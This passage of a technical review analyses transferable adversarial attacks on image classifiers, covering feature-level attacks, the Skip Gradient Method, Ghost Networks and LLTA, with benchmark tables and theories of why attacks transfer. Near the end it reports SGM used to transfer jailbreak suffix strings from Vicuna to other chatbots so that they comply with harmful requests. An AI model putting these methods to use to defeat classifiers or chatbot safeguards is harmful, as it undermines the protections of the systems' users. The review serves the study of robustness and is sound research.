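Li and colleagues noticed part of this connection in their 2023 paper. ILA's guide points roughly along the gradient of the loss at the clean image's features, so ILA and NAA can both be seen as attacks that keep using a gradient from the clean features while the image moves away from them. ILPD is milder because it recomputes the gradient at every step, but at a point that it has pulled most of the way back to the clean features.

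Later attacks mostly look for better weights. Xiaosen Wang and colleagues summarise several of them in the benchmark:

- The Random Patch Attack (RPA) keeps FIA's loss but masks whole patches of various sizes instead of single pixels.
- The Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA) computes the weights from images along the path of an iterative attack, much as the regression variant of ILA collects its guides. The aim is to weaken features peculiar to the surrogate and strengthen those that other models share. BFA also changes FIA's loss to treat supporting and opposing features differently.
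- The Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA) perturbs the features directly, several times over and guided by their importance, and then looks for pixels that produce the perturbed features. The other attacks reach the features only through changes to the image.

### What the benchmark found

The 2026 benchmark ran all of these attacks under its standard protocol. The table gives success rates on three of the targets, the published average, and an average recalculated from the individual columns without the surrogate, ResNet-50.

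| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Published average | Without ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| ILA | 68.7% | 33.4% | 12.8% | 37.7% | 34.5% |
| FIA | 71.2% | 40.2% | 12.6% | 38.6% | 36.2% |
| NAA | 61.6% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 40.5% | 36.9% |
| RPA | 85.8% | 76.3% | 35.9% | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| ILPD | 87.4% | 72.2% | 44.6% | about 63% | about 60% |
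| P2FA | 97.9% | 84.0% | 43.7% | 69.3% | 66.8% |
| BFA | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% | 71.6% | 68.9% |

Some of the published averages do not match the columns they summarise. ILA's thirteen figures average 39.4% and FIA's 41.0%. Recomputing the averages moves ILA from slightly below MI-FGSM to slightly above it. The discrepancies are too small to affect the main pattern, which is that ILA, FIA and NAA barely improve on MI-FGSM, while the four attacks below them in the table improve on it by more than 20 points. TAP, the oldest method, averages about 48%, well ahead of the three that followed it. The regression variant of ILA has a published average of 36.8%, lower than ILA's, although it outperformed ILA in its own paper.

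The mix of target models explains part of the difference from the original papers' results. On both VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, ILA beats MI-FGSM by 11 points and FIA beats it by 12 to 13. FIA's average gain is only about two points on the four transformers and their relatives, and close to zero on the five defences. Neither the FIA nor the NAA experiments included a transformer, and their adversarially trained networks were much easier to fool than the benchmark's. In the benchmark, FIA raises the adversarially trained model's error only from 40.6% to 41.1%, and even BFA raises it only to 44.6%.

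But the gains also shrink when the target is the same. In the original FIA experiments, switching from MI-FGSM to FIA added 28 points against Inception-v3 with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. In the benchmark, the same switch adds 3 points with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Both experiments used the same budget, number of steps and collection of 1,000 images. The remaining differences include the surrogate's depth and weights, the target's weights, and the layer under attack. A layer chosen by trial and error on older networks may not suit newer weights.

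For ILA, the number of steps may matter more. The large gains in the 2020 ImageNet test came from a second stage of 100 steps, ten times the benchmark's setting. Huang and colleagues improved on MI-FGSM with a second stage of ten steps, but the gain was modest.

In the ILPD experiments, which used a ResNet-50 surrogate and 100 steps, NAA averaged 46.4% against MI-FGSM's 28.6%. That 18-point lead shrinks to 2 points in the benchmark, so the surrogate's architecture cannot be the whole explanation. In the benchmark, NAA also fools ResNet-50 itself on only 84.7% of images, whereas in its own paper it fooled every surrogate on at least 93%. An attack that had merely overfitted should do well on its own surrogate, so it seems more likely that NAA was run at an unsuitable layer or for too few steps.

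ILPD kept its advantage over MI-FGSM, which was 28 points in its own paper and about 25 in the benchmark. It was also the least sensitive to the choice of layer, which fits the suspicion that layer choice hurt the other attacks but is far from proof. RPA uses the same loss as FIA, so its result could mean that masking patches gives much better weights than masking pixels. RPA may also have used a better layer or better settings for this ResNet-50. Running FIA and RPA at every layer of the same surrogate, with both the old and the new weights, would separate these explanations.

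## Why disturbing intermediate features carries over to other networks

The usual explanation for why feature attacks transfer is that networks trained on the same data learn much the same features up to some depth and then diverge. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (2018), an earlier version of the ILA paper, gives this as the motivation for attacking a hidden layer. An attack on a layer before the networks diverge damages features that the target model also relies on, whereas an attack on the class scores can exploit behaviour specific to the surrogate's last layers.

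The argument has three premises:

1. Networks trained on the same data learn similar features in their early and middle layers.
2. Features in later layers are more specific to one network.
3. An image that disturbs a shared feature in the surrogate also disturbs it in the target, and the target then misclassifies the image.

If early features are the most alike across networks, layers near the input should be good places to attack. If late features are specific to one network, attacks on layers closer to the output should be less successful against other networks but no less successful against the surrogate. To explain why the first layer isn't the best one to attack, the argument must also assume that a disturbance does more damage in deeper layers, perhaps because later layers can absorb a change in a few edges. With that assumption, it predicts that the best layer to attack is just before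 the networks diverge.

This explanation also seems to imply that the best layer to attack depends on the target. The features of two networks with similar designs should diverge at a later layer than those of two very different networks, so the attacker should be able to target a deeper layer when the target network is similar in design to the surrogate.

### The best layer in practice

Huang and colleagues ran ILA at every major layer of four CIFAR-10 networks and recorded the layer at which the attack did the most damage. The table counts layer positions from the input. In one column, ILA's guide comes from DeepFool, an attack that makes very small perturbations by stepping towards the nearest decision boundary.

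| Surrogate (positions tried) | Best against other networks, I-FGSM guide | Best against other networks, DeepFool guide | Best against the surrogate itself, I-FGSM guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (7) | 5th | 5th | 6th |
| SENet18 (7) | 5th | 5th or 6th | 7th |
| DenseNet121 (10) | 7th | 7th or 8th | 10th |
| GoogLeNet (13) | 4th | 10th | 12th |

These results support the claim that late layers are specific to one network. Each surrogate was easiest to fool by disturbing features at one of its last two positions, but the best position for fooling other networks was always earlier.

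There is less support for the prediction that the best layer depends on the target. With I-FGSM as the guide, each surrogate's best layer was the same for all three targets. ResNet18's fifth position, for example, was best against both SENet18, which also uses residual blocks, and GoogLeNet, which doesn't. ResNet18's seven positions may be too few to reveal a small difference, but GoogLeNet had thirteen, and its best layer didn't vary either.

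GoogLeNet's best layer moved from the fourth position to the tenth when the guide changed. The networks were the same in both cases, so the move cannot be due to a change in where they diverge. The two positions performed nearly equally under I-FGSM. On ResNet18, ILA beat plain I-FGSM at every intermediate layer. These results suggest that transfer changes gradually with depth, with no sharp point of divergence.

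In the later version of their paper, Huang and colleagues give a different explanation for which layer works best. They define the best transfer direction as the perturbation within the budget that fools the most networks in a large set, and treat ILA's guide as an approximation to it. They estimated this direction with a perturbation made to fool all four of their networks. In the surrogate's features, the angle between this estimate and the I-FGSM perturbation shrinks with depth, so the guide improves towards the output. The rest of the network after the chosen layer also becomes more linear with depth, which suits an attack that pushes features along a straight line. But at the very end, the surrogate's decision boundary is exactly linear in its features, while the boundary shared by most networks probably is not, so following the surrogate's boundary there can lead away from the shared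 one.

They tested this by giving ILA the perturbation that fools all four networks as its guide. The attack improved much more at early layers than at late ones. Some improvement was inevitable, since the new guide was made using the targets. But the difference between early and late layers suggests that attacks on early layers had worked poorly largely because I-FGSM's guide was poor there. To study the last layers, they added three linear layers to the end of ResNet18, with and without activation functions. ILA's success fell less steeply with activation functions, which links part of the decline at late layers to linearity.

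This explanation is compatible with the shared-feature argument. It assumes that networks share weaknesses and explains only which layer is best for exploiting them.

### Measuring similarity between layers

Layer experiments test the shared-feature argument only indirectly. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, measured the similarity directly for twenty convolutional networks from torchvision, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). To compare two layers, CKA takes the same set of images and builds a table for each layer of how similar the activations are for each pair of images. It then scores the agreement between the two tables from 0 to 1. Individual neurons do not have to match. Rotating a layer's activations changes the individual numbers but not the table, so a layer and its rotated copy score 1.

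Similarity was highest in the first layers, fell through the middle and rose again near the end. The high start fits the argument, but the rest of the pattern is harder to reconcile with it. These networks are least alike in the middle layers, where feature attacks tend to work best, and more alike in the supposedly specific last layers. Klause and Bunzel attribute the late rise to the similar final structures, such as fully connected layers, found in many networks. Accurate classifiers must also give most images the same label, which forces some agreement near the output. Low similarity in the middle does not rule out shared weaknesses there, because CKA reflects everything a layer represents, while an attack may need only a few directions on which both networks depend.

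Klause and Bunzel then compared similarity with transfer success for fourteen combinations of attack and goal. The similarity of whole networks varied little, from 0.32 to 0.57. Four correlation measures gave some sign of a relationship when the surrogate was AlexNet, a VGG or a DenseNet, but not when it was a ResNet or RegNet. No single attack showed a consistent relationship across all the networks. A second score, which compared only layers at similar relative depths, did not give a clearer result.

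A decision tree trained to predict transfer success from the similarity score and the two networks' layer counts came within one percentage point in 96% of cases for targeted black-box attacks. For white-box attacks, which include FGSM and PGD, it came that close in only about 3% of cases, and its errors were larger than those from always guessing the average.

Klause and Bunzel's success rates are puzzling. Transferred images succeed 92% of the time for DeepFool and about 93% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, another method that looks for a very small perturbation, but only 46% for untargeted PGD. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner images hardly transferred, leaving other networks with more than 80% accuracy. Klause and Bunzel's figures would make more sense as the share of images that the target still classified correctly. If so, the weak correlations would stand,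 because the study used only their absolute size, but its finding that larger networks are easier to fool would be reversed.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) nevertheless recommends using CKA to choose surrogates for testing a new model, with at least one very similar to the model and at least one dissimilar. Including both is sensible because similarity predicts transfer so poorly.

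### Which components make networks alike

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, turned the question around and used transfer to define similarity. For networks $A$ and $B$, they took the images that both classify correctly, attacked each network with 50 steps of PGD at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, and tried the results on the other. If $p_{A \to B}$ is the share of images made on $A$ that fool $B$, their score is

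$$\mathrm{SAT}(A, B) = \log\left(100 \cdot \frac{p_{A \to B} + p_{B \to A}}{2}\right)$$

with a small floor to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. They computed it for every pair among 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%. For comparison, they also trained several versions of ResNet-50 and of ViT-S, a small vision transformer. The percentages below come from reversing the logarithm of each average score, so they are typical success rates and not exact means.

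| What differs between the two networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime, such as augmentation or type of supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |
| Architecture (all 69 networks) | 2.73 (15%) | 2.73 (15%) |

Shared training data is not enough for strong transfer. All 69 networks were trained on ImageNet, yet a typical attack on one fools another only about 15% of the time. The training method also matters when the architecture stays fixed, since attacks transfer between ResNet-50s trained in different ways on only about a quarter of images. This makes it more plausible that the newer ResNet-50 weights contribute to the gap between the 2026 benchmark and older papers.

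To find out which parts of an architecture matter, Hwang and colleagues described each network by thirteen components and fitted a model that predicts the score from the differences between two networks. They then shuffled one component at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. The base architecture (convolutional network, transformer or MLP-Mixer) mattered most. The design of the stem, where the image enters the network, mattered about as much as normalisation, activation function and attention. Depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately to save computation, made little difference.

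Grouping the networks by their scores put ConvNeXt-T with Swin-T and other transformers. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network, but like many transformers it has layer normalisation, a GELU activation function and a stem that cuts the image into 4 by 4 patches. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation was in the same group as the ordinary ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, so changing that one component did not separate the two networks at this coarse level.

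Network components tend to occur together. For example, most transformers use both layer normalisation and GELU, so a statistical model can't cleanly separate their effects. The score is also not evidence that shared features cause transfer, because it only measures transfer. Testing for causation would require changing the features while holding other things fixed.

### The same function with rotated hidden layers

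Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a reason to doubt that damage to a hidden layer carries over at all. They claim that attacks that change the input can transfer to another network, while attacks that perturb hidden activations directly do not unless the two networks' hidden layers happen to align.

Their proof uses a network that turns an image into hidden activations $\phi(x)$ and reads out a single score $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network has transformed activations and a readout that compensates:

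$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^\top w$$

Here $Q$ is any invertible matrix, such as a rotation. The two transformations cancel, so $\tilde{f}(x) = f(x)$ for every image.

Suppose an image gives the first network the activations (2, 1), and its readout is (1, 0), so the score is 2. The second network's hidden layer is rotated by 90 degrees relative to the first, so its activations are (−1, 2), its readout is (0, 1) and its score is also 2. An attacker now adds (−3, 0) to the first network's activations, which become (−1, 1), and the score drops to −1. Adding the same (−3, 0) to the second network's activations gives (−4, 2), but the score stays at 2 because the change is perpendicular to that network's readout.

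Now suppose the attacker finds an altered image that moves the first network's activations from (2, 1) to (−1, 1). For the same image, the second network produces the rotated activations (−1, −1) and a score of −1. The attack transfers perfectly because the second network's early layers express the perturbation in that network's coordinates.

For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, Gupta and colleagues calculate how much of the harm remains when the best perturbation for the first network's activations is applied directly to the second's. The harm to the second network, as a fraction of the harm to the first, is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. This cosine averages zero, is negative half the time, and has a typical size of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. For the last hidden layer of a ResNet18, which has 512 dimensions, that is about 3.5%.

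They also trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. For twenty images of one class, they looked for a single perturbation that would get them all classified as another chosen class, adding it either to the pixels or to the activations of one layer. Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks the attack had not used. Activation perturbations did much worse on those networks, even when the attack had used seven networks at once. The first layer was a partial exception, possibly because the networks' representations have diverged less there. The smallest perturbation bound was 0.25. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, that is four times the usual 16/255, so the pixel perturbations would have been easy to see.

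ILA, FIA and the other feature attacks transfer because, although they measure progress at a hidden layer, they produce an altered image, and the target computes its own activations from that image. If two networks differ only by a rotation of the hidden layer's activations, ILA takes the same steps on both and produces the same image. Its objective is the dot product $d \cdot v$ of two displacements, and rotating both leaves the product unchanged. FIA's weighted sum is unchanged by any invertible matrix $Q$ applied to the activations, because its weights are gradients, which are transformed by the inverse transpose of $Q$.

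The shared-feature argument therefore requires only that the target be sensitive to the same changes in the image as the surrogate, not that it have the same activations. But the proof does not show why a feature attack should transfer better than an attack on the class scores. If two networks compute the same function, every adversarial image transfers between them, including those from plain I-FGSM. Real networks compute different functions, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may differ by more than a rotation.

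### Features in superposition

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reason why separately trained networks might be sensitive to the same changes. The paper uses "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's activations that represents a concept. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature also changes the measured strength of others. An attacker can exploit this interference by activating features in combinations that natural images do not produce.

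Their theory uses a linear network. A matrix $W$ compresses the input into a small hidden layer, and each class $c$ has a vector $w_c$ that reads out its score. The perturbation of a given length that best raises class $k$ over class $j$ is proportional to

$$W^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

In this model, each input therefore moves according to how its class's direction overlaps with $w_k - w_j$. Let class 1 point along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). If class 3 points along (0.7, 0.7), it has no overlap with the difference (−1, 1), and an attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the inputs for class 3 unchanged. If class 3 points along (0.7, −0.7), the overlap is −1.4 and the attack suppresses those inputs strongly. The best perturbation for one arrangement is therefore wrong for the other.

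A proposition then states when two models share their best attacks. If an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates or reflects the hidden layer without changing lengths or angles, turns $W$ into $QW$ and every $w_c$ into $Qw_c$, the best perturbation is the same:

$$(QW)^\top (Qw_k - Qw_j) = W^\top Q^\top Q\,(w_k - w_j) = W^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

The last step holds because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. Such models also produce identical class scores for every input, so this is essentially the same case as the rotated pair. The new claim is that correlations in the training data can push separately trained networks towards such a shared arrangement.

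Stevinson and colleagues tested this with a toy model in which each input number is evidence for one class and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. For each of three conditions, they trained ten models from different random seeds and tried attacks between all 45 pairs. Similarity in the table is the correlation between two models' sets of angles between class directions, for six classes in two dimensions.

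| Training data | Similarity of arrangement | Transfer success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs active independently | 0.18 | 5% |
| Each class's inputs tend to be active with those of one partner class | 0.47 | 33% |
| Classes form a ring, and neighbours tend to be active together | 0.92 | 98% |

Stronger correlations leave fewer good ways to arrange the classes, so different seeds end up with similar arrangements. Changing the correlations also changes the inputs under attack, so the arrangement is not the only difference between the conditions. In a separate test, the model had as many hidden dimensions as classes and could put every class at right angles to the rest, and a thousand attempts produced no adversarial examples.

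This is good evidence that superposition can cause both vulnerability and transfer, but it doesn't establish that superposition does so in ImageNet networks. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. The toy networks are linear and differ only in their seeds, whereas Hwang and colleagues found that architecture affects transfer more than seeds do. Real networks also differ in whether they have fewer dimensions than classes. ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 dimensions, but ResNet-50, the usual surrogate, computes them from 2,048. For the classes to be in superposition in ResNet-50, the network would have to use far fewer dimensions than it has. Training can have that effect. In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions in effective use from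 29 to 6.

They also tested image classifiers with a narrow layer inserted before the class scores. They compared each attack's effect on the classes other than the original and the new one with the effect that the class directions predict. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions and 0.16 when they had ten dimensions. The arrangement of classes was also similar from seed to seed. These tests concern the structure of the perturbations and the consistency of the arrangements, so they support transfer between image classifiers only indirectly. They also concern the final layer, where ILA transfers poorly. Extending the account to the middle of a network would first require identifying the features there.

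The shared arrangement also disappeared in a more realistic case. Stevinson and colleagues took a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet, added the narrow layer and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. The classes ended up evenly spaced, in an order that varied randomly between seeds. They attribute this to accuracy of nearly 100%, since a network that confuses no classes has no pattern of confusions to shape the arrangement. ImageNet classifiers like those in Hwang and colleagues' comparison misclassify about a fifth of images, so they may keep some of that pattern. The superposition account predicts that attacks should transfer poorly between the fine-tuned networks, so measuring that transfer would test the account directly.

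## Skip connections and the Skip Gradient Method

Feature attacks replace the classification loss with a quantity computed at a hidden layer. An attacker can also keep the classification loss and change how its gradient flows back to the pixels. *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known attack of this kind, the Skip Gradient Method (SGM), for residual networks. The researchers found that gradients through the skip connections produce attacks that transfer better than those produced by gradients through the residual modules, so SGM reduces the gradients through the residual modules.

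### Splitting the gradient into paths

Take three residual blocks in a row, each of which adds the output of its residual module to its input:

$$z_1 = z_0 + f_1(z_0), \qquad z_2 = z_1 + f_2(z_1), \qquad z_3 = z_2 + f_3(z_2)$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss $J$ at the first block's input is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_0} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_3}\,(1 + f_3')(1 + f_2')(1 + f_1')$$

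Here $f_i'$ is the derivative of module $i$, and each 1 comes from a skip connection. (In a real network these are matrices, and the 1 is the identity.) Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms:

$$1 + f_1' + f_2' + f_3' + f_2'f_1' + f_3'f_1' + f_3'f_2' + f_3'f_2'f_1'$$

Each term corresponds to one path back through the network. At every block the gradient can pass through either the skip connection or the module, so three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. The term 1 corresponds to the path that uses only skip connections, and the last term to the path through all three modules.

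SGM multiplies each module's derivative by a decay factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The product becomes

$$1 + \gamma\,(f_1' + f_2' + f_3') + \gamma^2 (f_2'f_1' + f_3'f_1' + f_3'f_2') + \gamma^3 f_3'f_2'f_1'$$

so a path through $k$ modules has weight $\gamma^k$, and $\gamma = 1$ gives the ordinary gradient. ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks and therefore 65,536 paths. Half the modules lie on an average path, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ a path through eight modules keeps only 1/256 of its weight.

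A two-pixel image shows how this changes the attack. Suppose the skip connections contribute the gradient (1, −0.4) and the residual modules contribute (0.2, 0.6). The sum is (1.2, 0.2), so I-FGSM, which uses only the signs, raises both pixels. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the sum is (1.1, −0.1), so the attack raises the first pixel but lowers the second. It lowers the second pixel for any $\gamma$ below two thirds.

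Because only the gradient's signs matter, halving the gradient through every module has the same effect as doubling it through every skip connection. The forward pass does not change, and the method needs no extra computation. The modified gradient is no longer the true gradient of the surrogate's loss. For a small enough step, the true gradient must be at least as good at raising that loss, so any advantage of the modified one must appear over longer steps or on other networks.

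### The original experiments

Wu and colleagues first ran I-FGSM on a ResNet-18, forcing the gradient through either the skip connection or the residual module in each of the last three blocks. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 16, and tested the adversarial images on VGG19. With the ordinary gradient, the attack fooled VGG19 on 52.52% of images. Skipping the last two residual modules raised this to 62.10%, while paths that used the modules instead of the skip connections did worse.

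They then tested SGM with eight surrogates and Inception-v3 as the target, using ten-step PGD with $\gamma = 0.5$ throughout. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers.

| Surrogate | PGD | PGD with SGM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.23% | 28.92% | 5.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 24.38% | 43.43% | 19.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.80% | 36.71% | 13.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 22.98% | 38.38% | 15.4 |
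| ResNet-152 | 26.56% | 44.84% | 18.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.71% | 57.38% | 26.7 |
| DenseNet-169 | 30.90% | 60.45% | 29.6 |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.01% | 65.48% | 29.5 |

The gains are far larger than the variation between the five runs, which was always below one point. A lower $\gamma$ works better for ResNets. With $\gamma = 0.2$, attacks crafted on ResNet-152 fooled Inception-v3 on 57.22% of images, compared with 50.22% for MI-FGSM and 53.95% for an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image.

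SGM's lead over MI-FGSM cannot come from a larger overall perturbation, because its root-mean-square change per pixel was 7.71, compared with 12.55 for MI-FGSM and 6.29 for PGD. SGM also combines well with other attacks. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, adding SGM to MI-FGSM raised success against the six other networks by 12 to 22 points.

The best $\gamma$ depended on the surrogate and hardly at all on the target. It was about 0.2 for ResNets and 0.5 for DenseNets. An attacker can therefore tune $\gamma$ by using the surrogate to attack another known network. This makes SGM easier to set up than FIA, whose layer was chosen by trial and error.

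### Adversarially trained targets

SGM also helped against Inception networks trained on adversarial examples from several other models. Against the version trained with examples from three models, it raised PGD's success rate from 12.5% to 31.6% with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, and from 18.2% to 41.5% with DenseNet-201. An attack that averages gradients over shifted copies of the image was stronger than SGM, with success rates of 45.4% and 42.8% on the same surrogates. Adding SGM to that attack raised them to 52.6% and 46.1%.

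SGM helps much less against more recent adversarially trained models. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024), a paper by SGM's developers, tests the method on three of them with a ResNet-50 surrogate. Success rose from 21.3% to 22.4% against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, from 8.8% to 11.0% against a second model, and from 4.0% to 4.5% against a third with a newer convolutional architecture. The gain was much larger against the input-cleaning defence HGD, where success rose from 11.8% to 29.5%. Feature attacks similarly made large gains against the older adversarially trained networks and almost none against the one in the 2026 benchmark.

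### Transformers and networks without skip connections

The 2024 paper extends SGM to any network whose paths differ in length. A transformer block has two modules, self-attention $A$ and a small feed-forward network $M$, with a skip connection around each. The same derivation gives

$$(1 + \gamma M')(1 + \gamma A') = 1 + \gamma M' + \gamma A' + \gamma^2 M'A'$$

so the path through both modules loses the most weight. Inception-v3 has no skip connections, but each of its blocks splits into parallel branches. In a block whose four branches contain one, one, two and three convolutional layers, SGM multiplies their gradients by $\gamma$, $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$ and $\gamma^3$. It leaves pooling layers alone.

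Yisen Wang and colleagues used ten-step attacks with a budget of 16 and $\gamma = 0.6$. The table shows success rates for PGD and then for PGD with SGM.

| Surrogate | VGG-16 | DenseNet-201 | TNT-S (a transformer) | Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.0% → 58.7% | 43.2% → 65.0% | 13.3% → 23.9% | 13.7% → 27.0% |
| ViT-B | 16.3% → 21.0% | 10.0% → 13.3% | 26.0% → 32.6% | 7.6% → 9.1% |
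| Inception-v3 | 29.7% → 45.4% | 14.1% → 21.4% | 10.0% → 17.2% | 29.6% → 44.9% |

SGM helps in every cell, though by only a few points for most attacks that use the transformer as the surrogate. SGM was added to 35 attacks in total, and most improved. A few entries look like copying errors. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, SGM reportedly raises PGD's success rate against ResNet-152 from 54.5% to 99.98%, higher than much stronger attacks in the same table. The results for one feature attack on ViT-B are also identical to those for an unrelated attack on every target.

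Two follow-up experiments show where gradient decay helps. On ViT-B, decaying only the feed-forward gradients did not improve transfer, and discarding the attention gradients made the attack worse than plain PGD. Improving transfer required a moderate decay of the attention gradients, and other attacks focus on those gradients alone. On Inception-v3, applying the decay once on the longest branch gave 28.9% against VGG-16, slightly below plain PGD, while applying it at every convolutional layer gave the 45.4% in the table.

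SGM also works for targeted attacks, at least with 300 steps. When one such attack was transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, SGM raised its success rate from 37.9% to 63.5%. Yisen Wang and colleagues also applied SGM to language models, using an attack that searches for a meaningless string of text that makes a chatbot comply with a harmful request. With Vicuna-7B as the surrogate, strings optimised over 25 requests worked on Pythia-12B for 70.0% of new requests with SGM and 50.5% without it. These experiments had only two runs each and counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The results were sensitive to $\gamma$. On MPT-7B, a factor of 0.8 raised success from 8.5% to 15.0%, but 0.6 lowered it to 2.0%.

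### A theory of limited reach

The 2024 paper offers a theoretical explanation based on the training data. Networks tend to fail on images unlike those they were trained on, so a perturbation that moves an image away from its class's data distribution should fool many of them. An existing score, AAI, measures how well an attack's direction matches the direction away from the data. The paper's proposition is that, for some $\gamma$ below 1, SGM's direction scores at least as high as the ordinary gradient's.

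The proposition covers one residual block with a two-dimensional input, two classes, a hinge loss and conditions on the module's first and second derivatives. The proof shows that the score is zero or negative with the ordinary gradient ($\gamma = 1$) and approaches zero as $\gamma$ approaches 0, so some smaller $\gamma$ must do at least as well. A $\gamma$ of nearly 0 would satisfy this argument, but in practice removing almost all of the residual gradient harms the attack. The theory does not explain why the best value lies in between.

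### Ghost Networks

Two years before SGM, Li, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, had also modified skip connections, but for a different reason. Attacks made on several networks at once transfer better than attacks made on one, and training several networks is expensive. Ghost Networks produce cheap variants of a single trained network by multiplying each skip connection by a random number:

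$$z_{i+1} = \lambda_i z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i), \qquad \lambda_i \text{ drawn uniformly from } [1 - \Lambda,\, 1 + \Lambda]$$

Unlike SGM's decay, this changes the forward pass, so each variant is a different classifier. For networks without skip connections, Yingwei Li and colleagues randomly delete activations instead. The attack can use a new variant at every step, which takes no more computation than attacking the original network.

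They tested the idea with a budget of 8 and ten steps. These are the average success rates against other networks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Networks attacked | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original ResNet-50 | 16.3% | 29.4% | 1 |
| One variant, used at every step | 8.4% | 17.4% | 1 |
| Ten variants, one at each step | 23.4% | 39.4% | 1 |
| The same ten variants together at each step | 28.8% | 44.5% | 10 |
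| A hundred variants, ten at each step | 35.9% | 50.6% | 10 |

A single variant is a much worse surrogate than the original network, so the gain must come from variety. The random factors average 1, so on average Ghost Networks do not strengthen the skip connections relative to the modules. Their success shows that varying the relative strength of the two routes helps even without such a shift, but it is no evidence for SGM's claim that skip gradients transfer better.

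*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) offers another explanation, arguing that methods of this kind reduce interactions within the perturbation, which are effects that appear only when several parts of the image change together. An attack that relies on many such effects is presumably more fragile on a new network. The paper applies this argument to both kinds of Ghost Network. However, smaller interactions could accompany better transfer without causing it.

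### Learned decay factors

SGM uses one factor for all modules and images. Fang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack*, gave every residual module its own factor and combined this with the variety of Ghost Networks. At each step of the attack, their method (LLTA) does the following:

1. Set all the factors to 0.5, then search for values that make the gradient at the pixels shorter.
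2. Make many variants of the surrogate by adding random amounts between −0.5 and 0.5 to the factors. Pair each variant with a copy of the image that may have been randomly resized and padded.
3. Use one group of these pairs to make a temporary perturbation, and compute a second gradient on another group with that perturbation in place.
4. Update the image with the sum of the gradients from both groups.

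The third step is a form of meta-learning: it checks a perturbation made on some variants against others, much as a transfer attack will later meet an unseen network. The variants differ only in the backward pass. In the forward pass, a block outputs

$$z + \gamma_i f(z) + C, \qquad C = (1 - \gamma_i) f(z)$$

which equals the usual $z + f(z)$. The method treats $C$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so only the share $\gamma_i$ of the module contributes.

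Fang and colleagues chose short gradients because they associate them with a more linear loss, and a more linear loss with better transfer. But the factors do not alter the surrogate's outputs, so they cannot make its actual loss more linear. Smaller factors usually shorten the gradient, so the search may be finding a stronger decay than 0.5, adapted to each module and image.

In tests on ImageNet networks, the attack nevertheless had a success rate 12.85% higher than that of the leading earlier methods. It also fooled Google's commercial image-recognition service on 42% of images, five percentage points more than the next best method.

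### Results in the 2026 benchmark

Xiaosen Wang and colleagues ran these attacks with momentum, under their standard protocol. The last column is calculated from their figures and again excludes the surrogate, ResNet-50.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained | Published average | Without ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
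| Ghost Networks | 77.4% | 51.6% | 18.2% | 41.6% | 43.9% | 39.2% |
| SGM | 73.2% | 45.9% | 18.9% | 41.3% | 46.5% | 42.1% |
| LLTA | 96.6% | 83.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 68.7% | 66.5% |

SGM gains nine points over MI-FGSM on unseen networks without extra computation. ILA, FIA and NAA each gain less than four points in the same benchmark. LLTA gains far more, but it computes many gradients at every step, which may explain part of its lead over SGM.

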